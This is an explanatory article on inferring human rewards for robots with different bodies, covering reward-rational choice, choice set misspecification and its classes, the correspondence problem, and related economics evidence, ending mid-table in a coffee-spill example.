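# Learning a reward from people for a robot that can do different things

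## What it means to learn a reward from someone with a different body

Reward learning is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning for inferring what people want from what they do or say. It is hard to write a goal by hand that leads to the right behaviour in every situation, so researchers use demonstrations, comparisons, instructions and other evidence of what people prefer. This evidence is easiest to interpret when the person and the robot can do the same things, but their abilities often differ.

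For example, a cleaner in an office kitchen might climb on a chair to wipe a dusty top shelf that she can't reach from the floor, while a robot on wheels watches. The robot can't climb, so copying her is no use to it, though its arm may be long enough to reach the shelf from the floor. Learning that the top shelf should be clean may still be very useful, provided the robot can separate that goal from everything the cleaner did only because she has legs and is not very tall.

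Roboticists call an agent's body, together with its controls, its *embodiment*. The embodiment fixes what the agent can sense, reach and do.

### Why learn a reward and not the motion

The *state* of the kitchen is how things are at a given moment; for example, the shelf is dusty and the chair is by the table. An *action* leads from one state to the next, and the *transition law* gives the probability of each possible next state. A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions. A *reward function* scores states, actions or whole trajectories, and the agent acts to make the total score high. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state.

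A *demonstration* is a trajectory a person carries out that shows how a task should be done, whether or not she means to teach anyone, so the cleaner's trip up the chair counts. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain given behaviour.

A robot could also copy the person without learning a reward. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) distinguishes IRL, which tries to learn the reward function, from imitation learning, which tries to learn the policy. Both start from expert demonstrations, though the paper adds that researchers don't agree on how to use the two terms. In its example of a demonstration, an expert steers the robot by remote control. Copying makes sense there because the robot can carry out every one of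 the expert's commands again. But the robot can't copy the cleaner's first step, which is to put a foot on a chair. One reason to learn the reward, according to Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is that the best policy for the expert may not suit an agent with a different body. Given a reward, the robot can make its own plan using the actions it has.

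The drawback of learning a reward is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The cleaner may care about dust, ticking off a checklist, or looking busy when the manager walks in. A robot that watches her once can at best assign some of these a higher probability than others, and for that it needs a model of how people choose.

### The reward-rational choice model

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single model that covers demonstrations and many other kinds of evidence. The robot treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that she picked roughly the best one according to the reward that the robot is trying to learn.

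The first is the *choice set*, C, which is everything the person could have done or said when she gave the evidence. Sometimes C is explicit. If an experimenter shows her two robot trajectories and asks which is better, C contains those two. If she switches the robot off, C contains switching it off and leaving it alone. For a demonstration, C is implicitly every trajectory she could have shown. Jeon and colleagues call an implicit set "risky" because the robot never observes it and may get it wrong.

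The second is the *grounding function*, ψ, which turns each option into a robot trajectory or a probability distribution over several. It is needed because the reward function in this model scores only robot trajectories, and an option might be a spoken sentence or a press of the off switch. Pressing the off switch becomes whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still until time runs out. The instruction "avoid the rug" becomes all the trajectories that stay off the rug, each equally likely. A push on the robot's arm becomes the planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the point she pushed the arm to.

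With both in hand, the probability that the person chooses option c\* is

P(c\* | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c\*))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), with the sum over every c in C.

Here r is a candidate reward function, and r(ψ(c)) is the score it gives to the robot trajectory that option c stands for. (If ψ gives a distribution over trajectories, the average score is used.) The exponential makes an option's probability rise steeply with its score, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. She picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best option when β is large. Researchers call such a chooser *Boltzmann-rational*. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for an option that is, on average, within some margin of the best. Of all the distributions that fit this assumption,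 the formula gives the one that assumes the least else about her. A wider margin means a lower β.

The robot then turns the formula round with Bayes' rule:

P(r | c\*) = (1/Z) · P(c\* | r, C) · P(r).

P(r) is the probability the robot assigned to the reward r before observing c\*, P(r | c\*) is the probability it assigns afterward, and Z is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one over all candidate rewards.

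Suppose the cleaner and the robot can both reach a vase on a low shelf. She can lift it and wipe underneath, or she can wipe round it. The robot considers two reward functions, one about dust and one about keeping the vase safe, and finds them equally probable. The dust reward gives lifting a score of 1 and wiping round a score of 0, and the vase reward reverses these scores. She lifts the vase. With β = 1, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.73 under the dust reward and 0.27 under the vase reward, so the robot's belief in the dust reward rises from 0.5 to 0.73. With β = 3, it rises to 0.95. When β is very large, the inference becomes a constraint, and the robot keeps only the rewards under which the chosen option scores at least as well as every other option in C.

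Now suppose that the vase is too heavy for her to move, and she wipes round it. Her choice set holds only that option, so her action is no evidence about what she prefers. The formula gives it a probability of 1 under both rewards, and the robot's belief doesn't change. Everything the robot knows about her alternatives enters the formula through the sum in the denominator.

For demonstrations, Jeon and colleagues let C be the set of all the robot's trajectories and let ψ be the identity, so each demonstration stands for itself. This fits a *kinaesthetic* demonstration, in which the person moves the robot's arm through the task, because the robot's own body performs the motion she is showing. It doesn't fit the cleaner on the chair, because her trajectory is not among the robot's and the reward function can't score it. The robot may also have trajectories that she could never perform. To use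 the model on her, a designer has to supply another choice set and a grounding that maps human motion to robot motion.

### Four things to keep apart

In these formulas, C stands for both the options the cleaner had when she chose and the options the robot believes she had, which it uses to update its beliefs. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the two sets separate symbols and studies what happens when they differ. Because the cleaner and the robot have different bodies, there are two more things to track, and it helps to list all four together.

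- **C_H, what the person could have done.** The cleaner could have climbed on the chair, left the shelf alone, or asked a taller colleague. Attention matters here as well as strength: if she never noticed the stepladder behind the door, it was in effect not among her options.
- **Ĉ, what the robot assumes the person could have done.** This is part of the robot's model of her, and a designer usually puts it there.
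- **A_R, what the robot can do.** It comes into play when the robot plans its own behaviour.
- **What the person believes the robot can do.** If the cleaner is teaching on purpose, this may shape what she decides to show.

The true C_H is hard to observe because people leave most of their options unused. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), which infers a partner's physical limits from how it helps to carry things, notes that an action not taken may be infeasible or just unnecessary. Designers tend to fall back on assuming that people have many options. According to *I Know What You Meant*, today's robots are designed as if every user could provide any demonstration.

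Nor is ability always a matter of yes or no. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, define a capability as the probability that an action succeeds, since an agent that means to pick up a jar may drop it. They split the transition law accordingly:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, ã) · P(ã | a), with the sum over the outcomes ã.

The agent attempts action a in state s, ã records whether the attempt succeeded or failed, and s′ is the state that follows. P(s′ | s, ã) describes the physics of the kitchen, which is the same for everyone. P(ã | a) depends on the agent, so a modeller can replace the cleaner with the robot by changing only this factor. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a person and a robot fill a shopping list that only the person knows, and each is unable to pick up certain items. The model separately represents the robot's estimate of the person's capability,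 the person's belief about the robot's capability, and the robot's true capability. Lee and colleagues warn that a robot may infer the wrong intention if it doesn't understand the person's capability.

People most often confuse the assumed choice set, Ĉ, with the robot's action space, A_R. Freedman and colleagues write the assumed choice set as C_Robot, or C_R for short, and say that it is "distinct from the robot's action space". Their experiments keep the two separate, since the simulated robot can always move one square in any of eight directions on a grid, and only the true and assumed choice sets vary between conditions. Still, the subscript can mislead readers, and so can a remark in the paper. Where the assumed set is smaller than the true one, the paper suggests this is "perhaps because the human is more versatile", which sounds like a comparison of two bodies.

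At least one informal online introduction to the paper makes this mistake. It defines the assumed choice set, Ĉ, correctly, but a few paragraphs later, when explaining a safety rule, it treats the set as a list of the robot's own abilities. Freedman and colleagues point out that if the person does something outside Ĉ, the robot has seen something it assumed was impossible, so its model of her must be wrong and it should go back to some safe default behaviour. In the introduction's example, a person jumps on a table to clean the top racks, and the robot reverts to the default because it knows that it couldn't do this itself.

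But the robot's own inability is no reason to revert. A robot can know that people climb on tables even if it cannot do so itself. If it reverted whenever a person used an ability it lacks, it would discard the cleaner's demonstration and every other one like it, even though its model of the person was correct. The opposite error is to change Ĉ to match the robot's body. This is no safer, because a wrong Ĉ can, in the worst case, lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth about the reward.

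### Which robot motion counts as the same

Even with the four kept apart, we still have to find the grounding function, for example to determine which robot trajectory a climb on a chair stands for. Researchers on imitation call this the *correspondence problem*. In *Like Me?*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2001) described imitation as a search for a mapping, possibly only a partial one, between two bodies. Their *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* states the problem more fully. Roughly, given an observed behaviour, the imitator must find and carry out actions with its own, possibly dissimilar, body that lead through corresponding sub-goals. Formally, a correspondence consists of one relation that pairs states of the demonstrator with states of the imitator and another that pairs their sequences of actions. Paired actions begun in paired states must end in paired states.

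An imitator's body can be matched to a demonstrator's in many ways. Dolphins that imitated human trainers used their tails where the trainers used their legs. Someone who faces a person with a raised left arm can raise her own left arm, or her right one as a mirror would. Which match is better depends on an error measure, which somebody has to choose. Suppose a robot imitates a person who climbs up to clean a shelf with a cloth. If the measure counts only actions, the robot succeeds by making climbing movements and waving a cloth, even if the shelf stays dusty. If it counts only the final state, any way of getting the shelf clean will do. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, give the example of a chess knight that imitates a queen. The knight can reach the queen's final square but can't slide across the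 squares in between, so how well it has copied the queen depends on whether the measure counts the path or the end point.

Recent systems use narrower correspondences between person and robot. *Nexus-VLA* (2026) matches the human wrist to the robot's end effector, the gripper or tool at the end of its arm, and describes the motion of both in the same coordinates. Human recordings train only the wrist part of the model, while robot recordings also train the joint commands. *EgoRecovery* (2026), which uses human demonstrations to teach robots to recover from failed attempts, transfers less, only a compact description of the correction the person intended. The robot's own observations and data determine the direction, the contact and the executable actions.

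Matching the robot's wrist to the person's calls for care. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey of robot models meant to work across many bodies, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out that the same displacement of the end effector need not produce the same physical behaviour on two robots. Even when the goal is the same, such as lifting a cup, a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp. For the cleaner's robot, a matched wrist would show where the cloth went, which helps if the robot can get a cloth there, but would leave open whether the cleaner cared about the dust, the order of the shelves or the stroke of the cloth.

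Here a learned reward has an advantage over imitation because it serves as the error measure, and a designer doesn't have to specify it because it is learned from the evidence. The correspondence problem remains, though, because someone still has to choose ψ, or choose which features of the kitchen the reward function can score.

### One reward for two bodies

Most of these methods also assume that a single reward function suits both bodies. In their experiments, Freedman and colleagues use one true reward to choose the simulated person's demonstration and later to score the robot's behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' model, the person's goal is also the robot's reward. Jeon and colleagues need the assumption too, most clearly when the robot infers preferences from the state of a room. An untrodden carpet, for example, suggests that people have taken care to walk round it. The reward must then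 score the trajectories people took, even though it is meant for a robot.

The assumption is plausible for outcomes, since a clean shelf is clean whoever wiped it, but less so for effort and risk. Suppose the cleaner has a bad knee and on most days leaves the top shelf alone. She could climb, so climbing belongs in C_H, and even a robot with a perfectly accurate Ĉ repeatedly sees her choose not to. If its reward function has a separate term for climbing, the robot can attribute her reluctance to that term and still value a clean shelf. If the function scores only the shelves, the robot will conclude that dust on the top shelf hardly matters and leave it there, even though its long arm could easily reach it. Gammelli and colleagues accordingly say only that rewards can *potentially* carry over from one robot to another. The robot may also drain its battery or tip over with its arm raised.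 The cleaner faces neither problem when she does the wiping herself, so her demonstrations contain no evidence about how much such things should count.

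## What goes wrong when the robot misjudges the person's options

If a robot is wrong about what else a person could have done, it can become sure of something false about what she wants, even when she behaves sensibly and it applies Bayes' rule correctly. Often the mistake doesn't change the robot's behaviour, and occasionally it helps, but in the worst case the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

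### A short cleaner and a tall robot

Suppose a cleaner might do one of three things: (a) wipe the lower shelves, (b) wipe all the shelves, including the top one, or (c) wipe nothing. The robot considers two reward functions. Reward 1 stands for "everything clean", and Reward 2 stands for "leave the top shelf alone", perhaps because somebody keeps fragile things there.

| | a: lower shelves | b: all shelves | c: nothing |
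|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The robot starts out finding the two rewards equally probable, and β = 1.

This cleaner is short and has nothing to climb on, so her true choice set, C_H, contains only a and c. She wipes the lower shelves. If the robot knows her choice set, it gives this action a probability of e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88 under both rewards, because they agree about a and c. Its belief correctly stays at 50/50, since she had no way to show what she thinks about the top shelf.

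Now suppose the robot is tall, and its designer wrongly assumes that the cleaner can reach whatever the robot can. The assumed choice set, Ĉ, then also contains b. Under reward 1 the probability of a is now e²/(e² + e³ + e⁰) = 0.26, because somebody who wanted everything clean would probably have wiped the top shelf too. Under reward 2 it is e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief in reward 2 rises from 50% to about 72%, because it attributes the unwiped top shelf to the cleaner's preferences when she couldn't reach it.

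More observation makes this worse. Each such day multiplies the odds in favour of reward 2 by 0.67/0.26, or about 2.56. After five days the odds are about 111 to 1, and the robot is 99% sure that it should leave the top shelf alone. Assuming that the cleaner chooses well more reliably also makes it worse. With β = 3, the robot is 95% sure after a single day.

Economists know the problem well, because they infer consumers' tastes from purchases with a model called the multinomial logit, which has the same form as the Boltzmann formula. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, show what happens when a researcher credits people with options they didn't have. For any option that the person did have, and an assumed set that contains all her true options, their result comes to this:

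P(a | r, Ĉ) = π(r) · P(a | r, C_H).

Here π(r) is the probability that someone with reward r, choosing freely from the assumed set, would have picked one of the options that the person really had. For the cleaner, π is 0.29 under reward 1 and 0.76 under reward 2, which gives the same ratio of 2.56 as before. So all the robot's supposed evidence about the top shelf comes from π, not from the cleaner. Because π takes the same values every day, more days of data don't average out its effect. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*, which means that it may not approach the true value no matter how much data the robot collects.

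How much the error matters depends on what the robot does next. Suppose it had started with a 60% belief in reward 1, and that it acts on the average of the two rewards, weighted by its belief. With the true choice set, its belief doesn't change. Wiping all the shelves then scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 on average, which beats the 2 for wiping only the lower ones, so the robot wipes everything. With the wrong choice set, its belief in reward 2 rises from 40% to 63%, the average score for wiping everything drops to 1.74, and the robot stops below the top shelf. The mistake lowers its actual score by one point if reward 1 is true, but raises it by one point if reward 2 is true, because the top shelf should then be left alone.

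### Five classes of mistake

Freedman and colleagues classify mistakes about the choice set in a way that separates these two outcomes. They first check whether the assumed set is smaller than the true one, larger, or partly overlaps with it, so that each contains options the other lacks. They then find the option with the highest true reward across both sets. They label the class A if the person could have chosen that option, and B if only the robot thinks she could have.

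| Class | The assumed set Ĉ | Could the person choose the best option? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | lacks some of her options and adds none | yes |
| A2 | has all her options and adds others | yes |
| A3 | lacks some of her options and adds others | yes |
| B2 | has all her options and adds others | no |
| B3 | lacks some of her options and adds others | no |

There is no B1, because if the robot adds nothing to the person's true options, it can't have added the best one. The classification also leaves out cases where she does something outside Ĉ, because the robot can detect these.

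The A and B classes differ in what the robot learns. In the A classes, a person who chooses well picks the best option in both sets, so her choice is at least as good as everything else in Ĉ. The robot may be wrong that she turned down a particular option, but it is right that she would have. In the B classes, the robot wrongly concludes that she prefers her choice to an option she would have chosen instead if she could.

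The short cleaner's robot adds b to her options, which puts the case in A2 or B2 depending on the true reward. If reward 2 is true, wiping the lower shelves is the best option, so the case belongs to A2 and the robot has learned something true despite misjudging her options. If reward 1 is true, the case belongs to B2 and the robot has learned something false. The robot can't tell which class it is in, because that depends on the reward it is trying to learn.

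### Tests in four gridworlds

To measure the harm from misjudging the person's options, Freedman and colleagues simulated both the person and the robot on four square boards of 20 by 20 cells. Each cell has a lava value between 0 and 1. The robot starts in the upper left corner, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal in the lower right corner or after 35 steps. The reward is a weighted sum of three terms: the lava the robot touches, the goal, and a fixed amount for every step. The robot knows that the goal's weight is 2.0, but it has to learn the weights on lava and steps, starting with a uniform belief over a range of candidates that includes the true ones.

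For each board, Freedman and colleagues collected every trajectory that is best under at least one candidate reward. They drew random pairs of a true and an assumed choice set from this collection, six pairs for each class on each board, or 24 per class. The simulated person demonstrates the trajectory in her true set with the highest true reward. The robot interprets this single demonstration once with the true choice set, which gives what the paper calls the correct belief, and once with the assumed set. It then averages the candidate rewards under each belief and computes the best policy for each average. The researchers score the resulting behaviour by the true reward.

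The paper compares the two beliefs by their *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. The *entropy change* is the entropy of the correct belief minus the entropy of the mistaken one. The mistake has made the robot overconfident if this value is positive and underconfident if it is negative.

The other measure is *regret*, which is the true reward the robot earns by acting on the correct belief minus the true reward it earns by acting on the mistaken one. Regret is negative when the wrong assumption produces better behaviour, as it does for the tall robot when reward 2 is true. It can't be negative under the more common definition, which compares the robot's behaviour with the best possible behaviour under the true reward. Zero regret doesn't mean that the robot behaves well, because it may do badly with both beliefs if the demonstration contains little evidence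 about the reward.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so in a typical case the mistake shifted the robot's belief, but not enough to change the reward it received.

The means differ more, but each class has only 24 cases. With standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.6, the standard error of each A-class mean is at least 0.1, so none of the three is distinguishable from zero. Freedman and colleagues remark that regret tends to be negative in A2, meaning that this mistake tends to help. There is good reason to expect this, because the comparisons the robot draws in A2 are all true, but a mean of −0.04 is weak evidence for it.

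B3 stands out for its largest regret, which was 24.7, compared with 1.6 in B2 and 1.2 in A3. If all 24 cases count equally, that one case accounts for about half of the B3 mean of 2.059. The lowest regret in B3 was about −1, so some robots in this class also did better by being wrong. The mean is better read as evidence that very large regret is possible in B3 than as an estimate of the regret to expect.

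Entropy change separated some of the classes more clearly. It averaged 0.256 in A1, where the robot overlooks some of the person's options, and −0.256 in A2, where it imagines extra ones. Robots tended to be overconfident in A1 and A3 and underconfident in A2 and B2, while B3 showed no clear tendency. Imagining extra options does not always make a robot cautious, however. The tall robot imagines extra options for the short cleaner and ends up overconfident whichever reward is true, because the correct belief was an even split.

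### How the robot can learn the opposite of the truth

The damage in B3 comes from cases in which the person's choice is the worst option in the assumed set. In the A classes, her choice is the best option in that set, so it can also be the worst only if all the options are equally good. In B2, the assumed set contains everything she could really do, so it normally includes at least one worse option that she turned down. In B3, the robot may have overlooked all the worse options and imagined only better ones.

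A small change to the shelves example illustrates this. Suppose reward 1, "everything clean", is the true reward, and the only other candidate is its exact opposite, which scores wiping the lower shelves −2, wiping all the shelves −3 and wiping nothing 0. The robot again starts at 50/50 with β = 1, and the short cleaner again wipes the lower shelves.

| What the robot assumes she could do | Class | Belief in "everything clean" |
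|---|---|---|
| a or c (correct) | none | 0.88 |
| a, b or c | B2 | 0.69 |
| a or b | B3 | 0.27 |

With the correct set, the robot has evidence that she wants less dust, because she could have wiped nothing but chose to wipe. Adding b weakens this evidence but doesn't cancel it. In the last row, the set also leaves out her option of going home without wiping anything. From the remaining options, the robot infers that she prefers dust, because she chose less cleaning over more.

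Freedman and colleagues give an example with the same structure from one of their boards. The true reward penalizes both lava and extra steps. The person has only two trajectories to choose from, both poor, and demonstrates the one that touches slightly less lava. A robot in B2 assumes that she could also have taken shorter routes through the same amount of lava. It correctly infers that she dislikes lava but wrongly infers that she likes long routes. A robot in B3 assumes that her trajectory was the longest of her options and touched the most lava, so it infers that she is trying to maximize both.

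B2 offers no protection when the person has only one option, because she hasn't turned anything down. The vase that is too heavy to lift is such a case. If the robot wrongly assumes that the cleaner could have lifted it, its belief that she is protecting the vase rises from 0.5 to 0.73, even if she cares only about dust. A person with a serious physical limitation may often have only one way to do a task.

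Random choice sets make these cases easy to study but are unrealistic, so in a further experiment on a fifth board, Freedman and colleagues gave the simulated person a more natural limitation. She considers only trajectories that end at the goal, since most people think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes that she also considered a trajectory that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. When she demonstrates a long route to the goal that runs through lava, the robot infers that she deliberately rejected the lava-free route, and its belief about the reward becomes badly wrong. Regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average, and the entropy change was −0.614, so the robot was also less confident than it should have been. In this one constructed case, all of the error came from one option that the robot wrongly assumed she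 had considered. She could have taken that route, and it was outside her choice set only because it never occurred to her.

### When mistakes cancel out

A1 and A2 have regrets of exactly 0.04 and −0.04 because swapping the true and assumed sets in an A1 case produces an A2 case with the opposite regret. Freedman and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that, under certain conditions, mistakes about the choice set do no harm on average.

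Suppose that some process produces pairs of choice sets, one true and one assumed, and that it is just as likely to produce any pair the other way round. Suppose also that the person would make the same choice, c, from either set in the pair. Write R(X, c) for the true reward that the robot earns if it interprets c as a choice from the set X and acts accordingly. When X is the true set and Y the assumed one, the regret is

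Regret(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c) = −Regret(Y, X).

Swapping the sets changes only the sign of the regret, because c stays the same. Both orders are equally likely, so the two regrets cancel and the expected regret is zero. The same argument works for entropy change and any other measure that changes sign when the sets swap places.

The proof is simple and relies almost entirely on the assumption that the person would choose the same thing from both sets. This holds in A1 and A2, where both sets contain the best option. But it rules out the case that matters most when bodies differ, where the person does something second-best because she can't do what she would prefer. If the short cleaner wants everything clean, she wipes only the lower shelves because she can't reach the top one, but she would wipe that too if she could.

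The symmetry between the two sets is also doubtful in practice, because designers tend to assume too many options rather than too few, as *I Know What You Meant* observes. Where the theorem does apply, it shows only that harmful and helpful mistakes balance over many cases, so any particular mistake can still be harmful. Based on their results, Freedman and colleagues advise leaning towards a large assumed set, but it is disputed whether assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few.

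### Evidence from people who were really choosing

These results all come from toy worlds, with random choice sets and simulated people who never make a poor choice. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling is not realistic. They also assume that the robot's list of candidate rewards includes the true one, which a real designer can't count on. The experiments therefore show what can go wrong and how, but not how often it will happen with real people.

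In a larger-scale study from economics, Crawford and colleagues simulated 1,000 shoppers who each made ten choices among up to five products. The shoppers always gave one product attribute a weight of 2, and the researchers estimated this weight assuming that all five products were always available. When that was true, the estimate was almost exactly right. When 10% of the shoppers lacked one product, picked at random, it fell to about 1.78. When 30% of them had only two of the five products, it fell to about 0.86, less than half the true value. The error was also larger when the shoppers would have liked the missing products more. When 10% of them lacked their favourite, the estimate was too low by 0.35 if the favourite was only slightly better than the second choice, and by 0.74 if it was much better.

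Crawford and colleagues also tried a more flexible model, in which shoppers may differ in their tastes. In several of the simulations this brought the average weight closer to the truth, but its estimates also showed large differences in taste among shoppers who in fact had the same tastes and differed only in what they could buy.

In real data nobody knows the true choice sets, but researchers can check how much their estimates depend on the sets they assume. Crawford and colleagues estimated how 532 women in the United Kingdom chose among chocolate bars, using records of 130,304 occasions on which one of them bought a snack to eat on the go. If each woman was assumed to consider every bar sold in the type of shop she was in, the average price coefficient was −1.777. If she was assumed to consider only bars she had bought before, it was roughly half that, −0.921, and the estimated effect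 of advertising fell by about two thirds, from 0.168 to 0.054. The larger assumed set made the women look more sensitive to price than the smaller one did, whereas in the simulations it made shoppers look less sensitive than they were, so a designer can't correct for the error by a fixed amount in a known direction.

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021) studied which deductible households chose for their car insurance, that is, how much of a claim they would pay themselves. The researchers knew every deductible on offer but not which ones a household had considered, so they assumed only that each household had considered at least a minimum number. For more than three in four households, the model could explain their choices only if they had considered some of the options and not others. Earlier studies had sometimes reported an implausibly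 strong aversion to risk. Once the researchers allowed for limited choice sets, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data. As with the short cleaner, what had looked like a strong preference could partly be the result of having fewer options to choose from.

An insurance customer who was never told about a deductible is in a different situation from a cleaner who can't reach a shelf, but the inference fails in the same way for both. The insurance data suggest that limited choice sets are common even where every option is formally open to everyone.

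### Common sense is a poor safeguard

A designer who checks whether the robot's conclusion sounds reasonable may miss such errors, because people are prone to a similar one. *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences* (Hu, Moon and VanEpps, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments with 10,092 adults in the United States. People who choose from a larger set tend to like their choice more, because a larger set is more likely to contain something that suits them. When participants predicted how much somebody else liked a chosen option, they consistently underestimated this effect. According to *Choice Context Matters* (Misbach, 2026), a summary from one of the researchers' universities, they treated a choice between two options much like a choice among six.

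The participants could reason correctly about the number of options when something drew their attention to it. They did better when they considered sets of several sizes at once or had to recall the set's size before making their prediction. None of the experiments involved robots, and they varied the number of options rather than which ones a person could take. Still, they suggest an easy precaution for anyone reviewing what a robot has inferred, which is to list the person's options before looking at the conclusion.

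### Whether advanced AI would make the worst mistake

The informal online introduction that confuses the assumed choice set with the robot's own abilities also predicts that advanced AI will fall into class B2 or B3. It argues that people and AI will each have options the other lacks, because a machine far more intelligent than people will think of options that no person could, and people will be able to do things that the machine can't as long as it has no body. It considers B3 highly probable if robotics catches up soon.

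This doesn't follow, because the machine's own abilities appear in neither of the two sets that the classes compare. A machine that can do many things people can't still has the right choice set, and avoids this kind of mistake, if it knows that people can't do them. For example, the tall robot knew how short the cleaner was. Her behaviour gave it no evidence about the top shelf, so it stayed at 50/50, which may be inconvenient but is much better than believing the opposite of the truth.

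Superior abilities lead to B3 only if the AI also misjudges people's abilities, for example by projecting its own onto them. A designer who applied the demonstration model of Jeon and colleagues unchanged to somebody with a different body would build in this projection. But a machine without a body that projected its own limits onto people would constantly see them do things its model ruled out, such as picking up a cup, and could tell from this that the model was wrong. Better robotics wouldn't move such a machine towards B3 either, because a machine that could do everything people can do, and more, would assume a set of options that contained all of theirs, which would put it in A2 or B2.

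Even in B3, the reward comes out reversed only if the person's choice is at or near the bottom of the assumed set. In half or more of the B3 cases that Freedman and colleagues simulated, the mistake did not make the robot perform any worse. More capable systems might judge people's abilities better than today's robots do, or they might misjudge them in new ways. The gridworld experiments can't show which will happen, because Freedman and colleagues drew the assumed sets at random and gave the robot the same eight moves in every case.

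## Estimating what the person could have done

When a robot finds the top shelf dusty after the cleaner has gone, it has to decide whether she couldn't reach the shelf or didn't want to wipe it. The robot can't tell which from her behaviour alone, however much it observes.

### Why watching is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Nobody can observe R or p directly, and the robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R). They prove that even if the robot knows this policy perfectly, and so can predict what she will do in every state, it can't tell what she wants. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the policy the robot sees, because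 one possible planner ignores the reward function and produces that policy regardless.

Their paper is about irrational people, but physical limits can be described in the same way, since someone who can't climb has a planner that never produces climbing. If a woman never cleans a high shelf, she may want it clean but be unable to reach it, or she may be able to reach it and not care. These explanations are different pairs of planner and reward that produce the same policy.

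Watching her in other kitchens may not help. A robot can narrow down the reward of someone who always acts optimally by observing her in many environments, but it has to know that she acts optimally. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. One of the simplest explanations is then that she wanted to do exactly what she did at every moment, dusty shelf included. For any sensible explanation, there is also one about as simple in which she wants the opposite and always does the opposite of what she wants. They conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the silly ones, because it has to describe in detail how a real person goes wrong.

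The robot therefore needs assumptions about people that it can't derive from their behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. The problem is less severe for physical abilities than the theorem suggests. The cleaner's reach can be measured with a tape measure regardless of what she wants, but no comparable instrument exists for forgetfulness or procrastination.

### Averaging over possible abilities

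A robot that is unsure what the cleaner can do could treat her choice set as one more unknown. Economists have done this with shoppers since Charles Manski proposed it in 1977. As Crawford and colleagues describe the method, the researcher works out how probable a choice would be from each possible choice set, then averages:

P(a | r) = Σ P(a | r, C) · P(C), with the sum over every set C that contains a.

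P(C) is the probability that the person had exactly the options in C. In the earlier example of the short cleaner, with β = 1 and the same two rewards, a robot that wrongly assumed she could reach the top shelf became 72% sure that she wanted it left alone. If the robot instead gives her a 50% chance of being able to reach the shelf, it becomes only 58% sure.

The difference grows with time. After five days, the robot with the wrong choice set was 99% sure. The robot that averages, and assumes that her reach doesn't change from day to day, is down to 55%, and it puts the chance that she can't reach the shelf at 89%. It can learn this because the model assumes that anyone who can reach the top shelf will wipe it now and then, if only by mistake. This is the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. If the robot assumed that she hardly ever made mistakes,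 it would take much longer to learn from the unwiped shelf that she couldn't reach it.

Averaging over the possible sets takes a lot of computation, because their number doubles with each added option. With ten options, 512 sets contain the chosen one, and with twenty there are more than half a million. The researcher also has to specify P(C), and Crawford and colleagues warn that the usual formulas give some probability to sets the person could never have had, which biases the result. Something that changes people's options without changing their tastes can help, such as a stepladder that is in the kitchen only on some days. But the method fails if ability depends on hidden preferences, as it would if the cleaners who care most about top shelves brought their own ladders.

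Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, apply a similar idea to inverse reinforcement learning. Their robot infers both the reward and the person's *construal*, the simplified picture of the world that she uses to plan. In their mazes, some blocks contain shortcuts. One simulated traveller prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but doesn't notice the shortcuts, so she reaches the pink goal in only one maze out of three. Inferring only the reward leads to the confident but wrong conclusion that she prefers yellow. Inferring the construal as well gives the right answer, pink, although the researchers had in effect specified which misunderstanding to look for.

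### Comparing her only with easier alternatives

It takes less work to fix a single assumed choice set and make it deliberately small. Ananth Jonnavittula and Dylan Losey propose this in *I Know What You Meant* (2021). In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. An expert could keep the cup upright, but this user's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee.

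Suppose a trajectory can spill zero, one, two, three or four quarters of the cup, and this user cannot spill fewer than three. The robot considers two rewards, one that subtracts a point for each quarter spilled and one that adds a point. It initially treats them as equally likely, and β = 1. The user spills three quarters.

| What the robot assumes she could do | Belief that she wants the cup upright |
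|---|---|
| spill three or four quarters (correct) | 0.73 |
| spill any amount, including none | 0.12 |
| only what she did | 0.50 |

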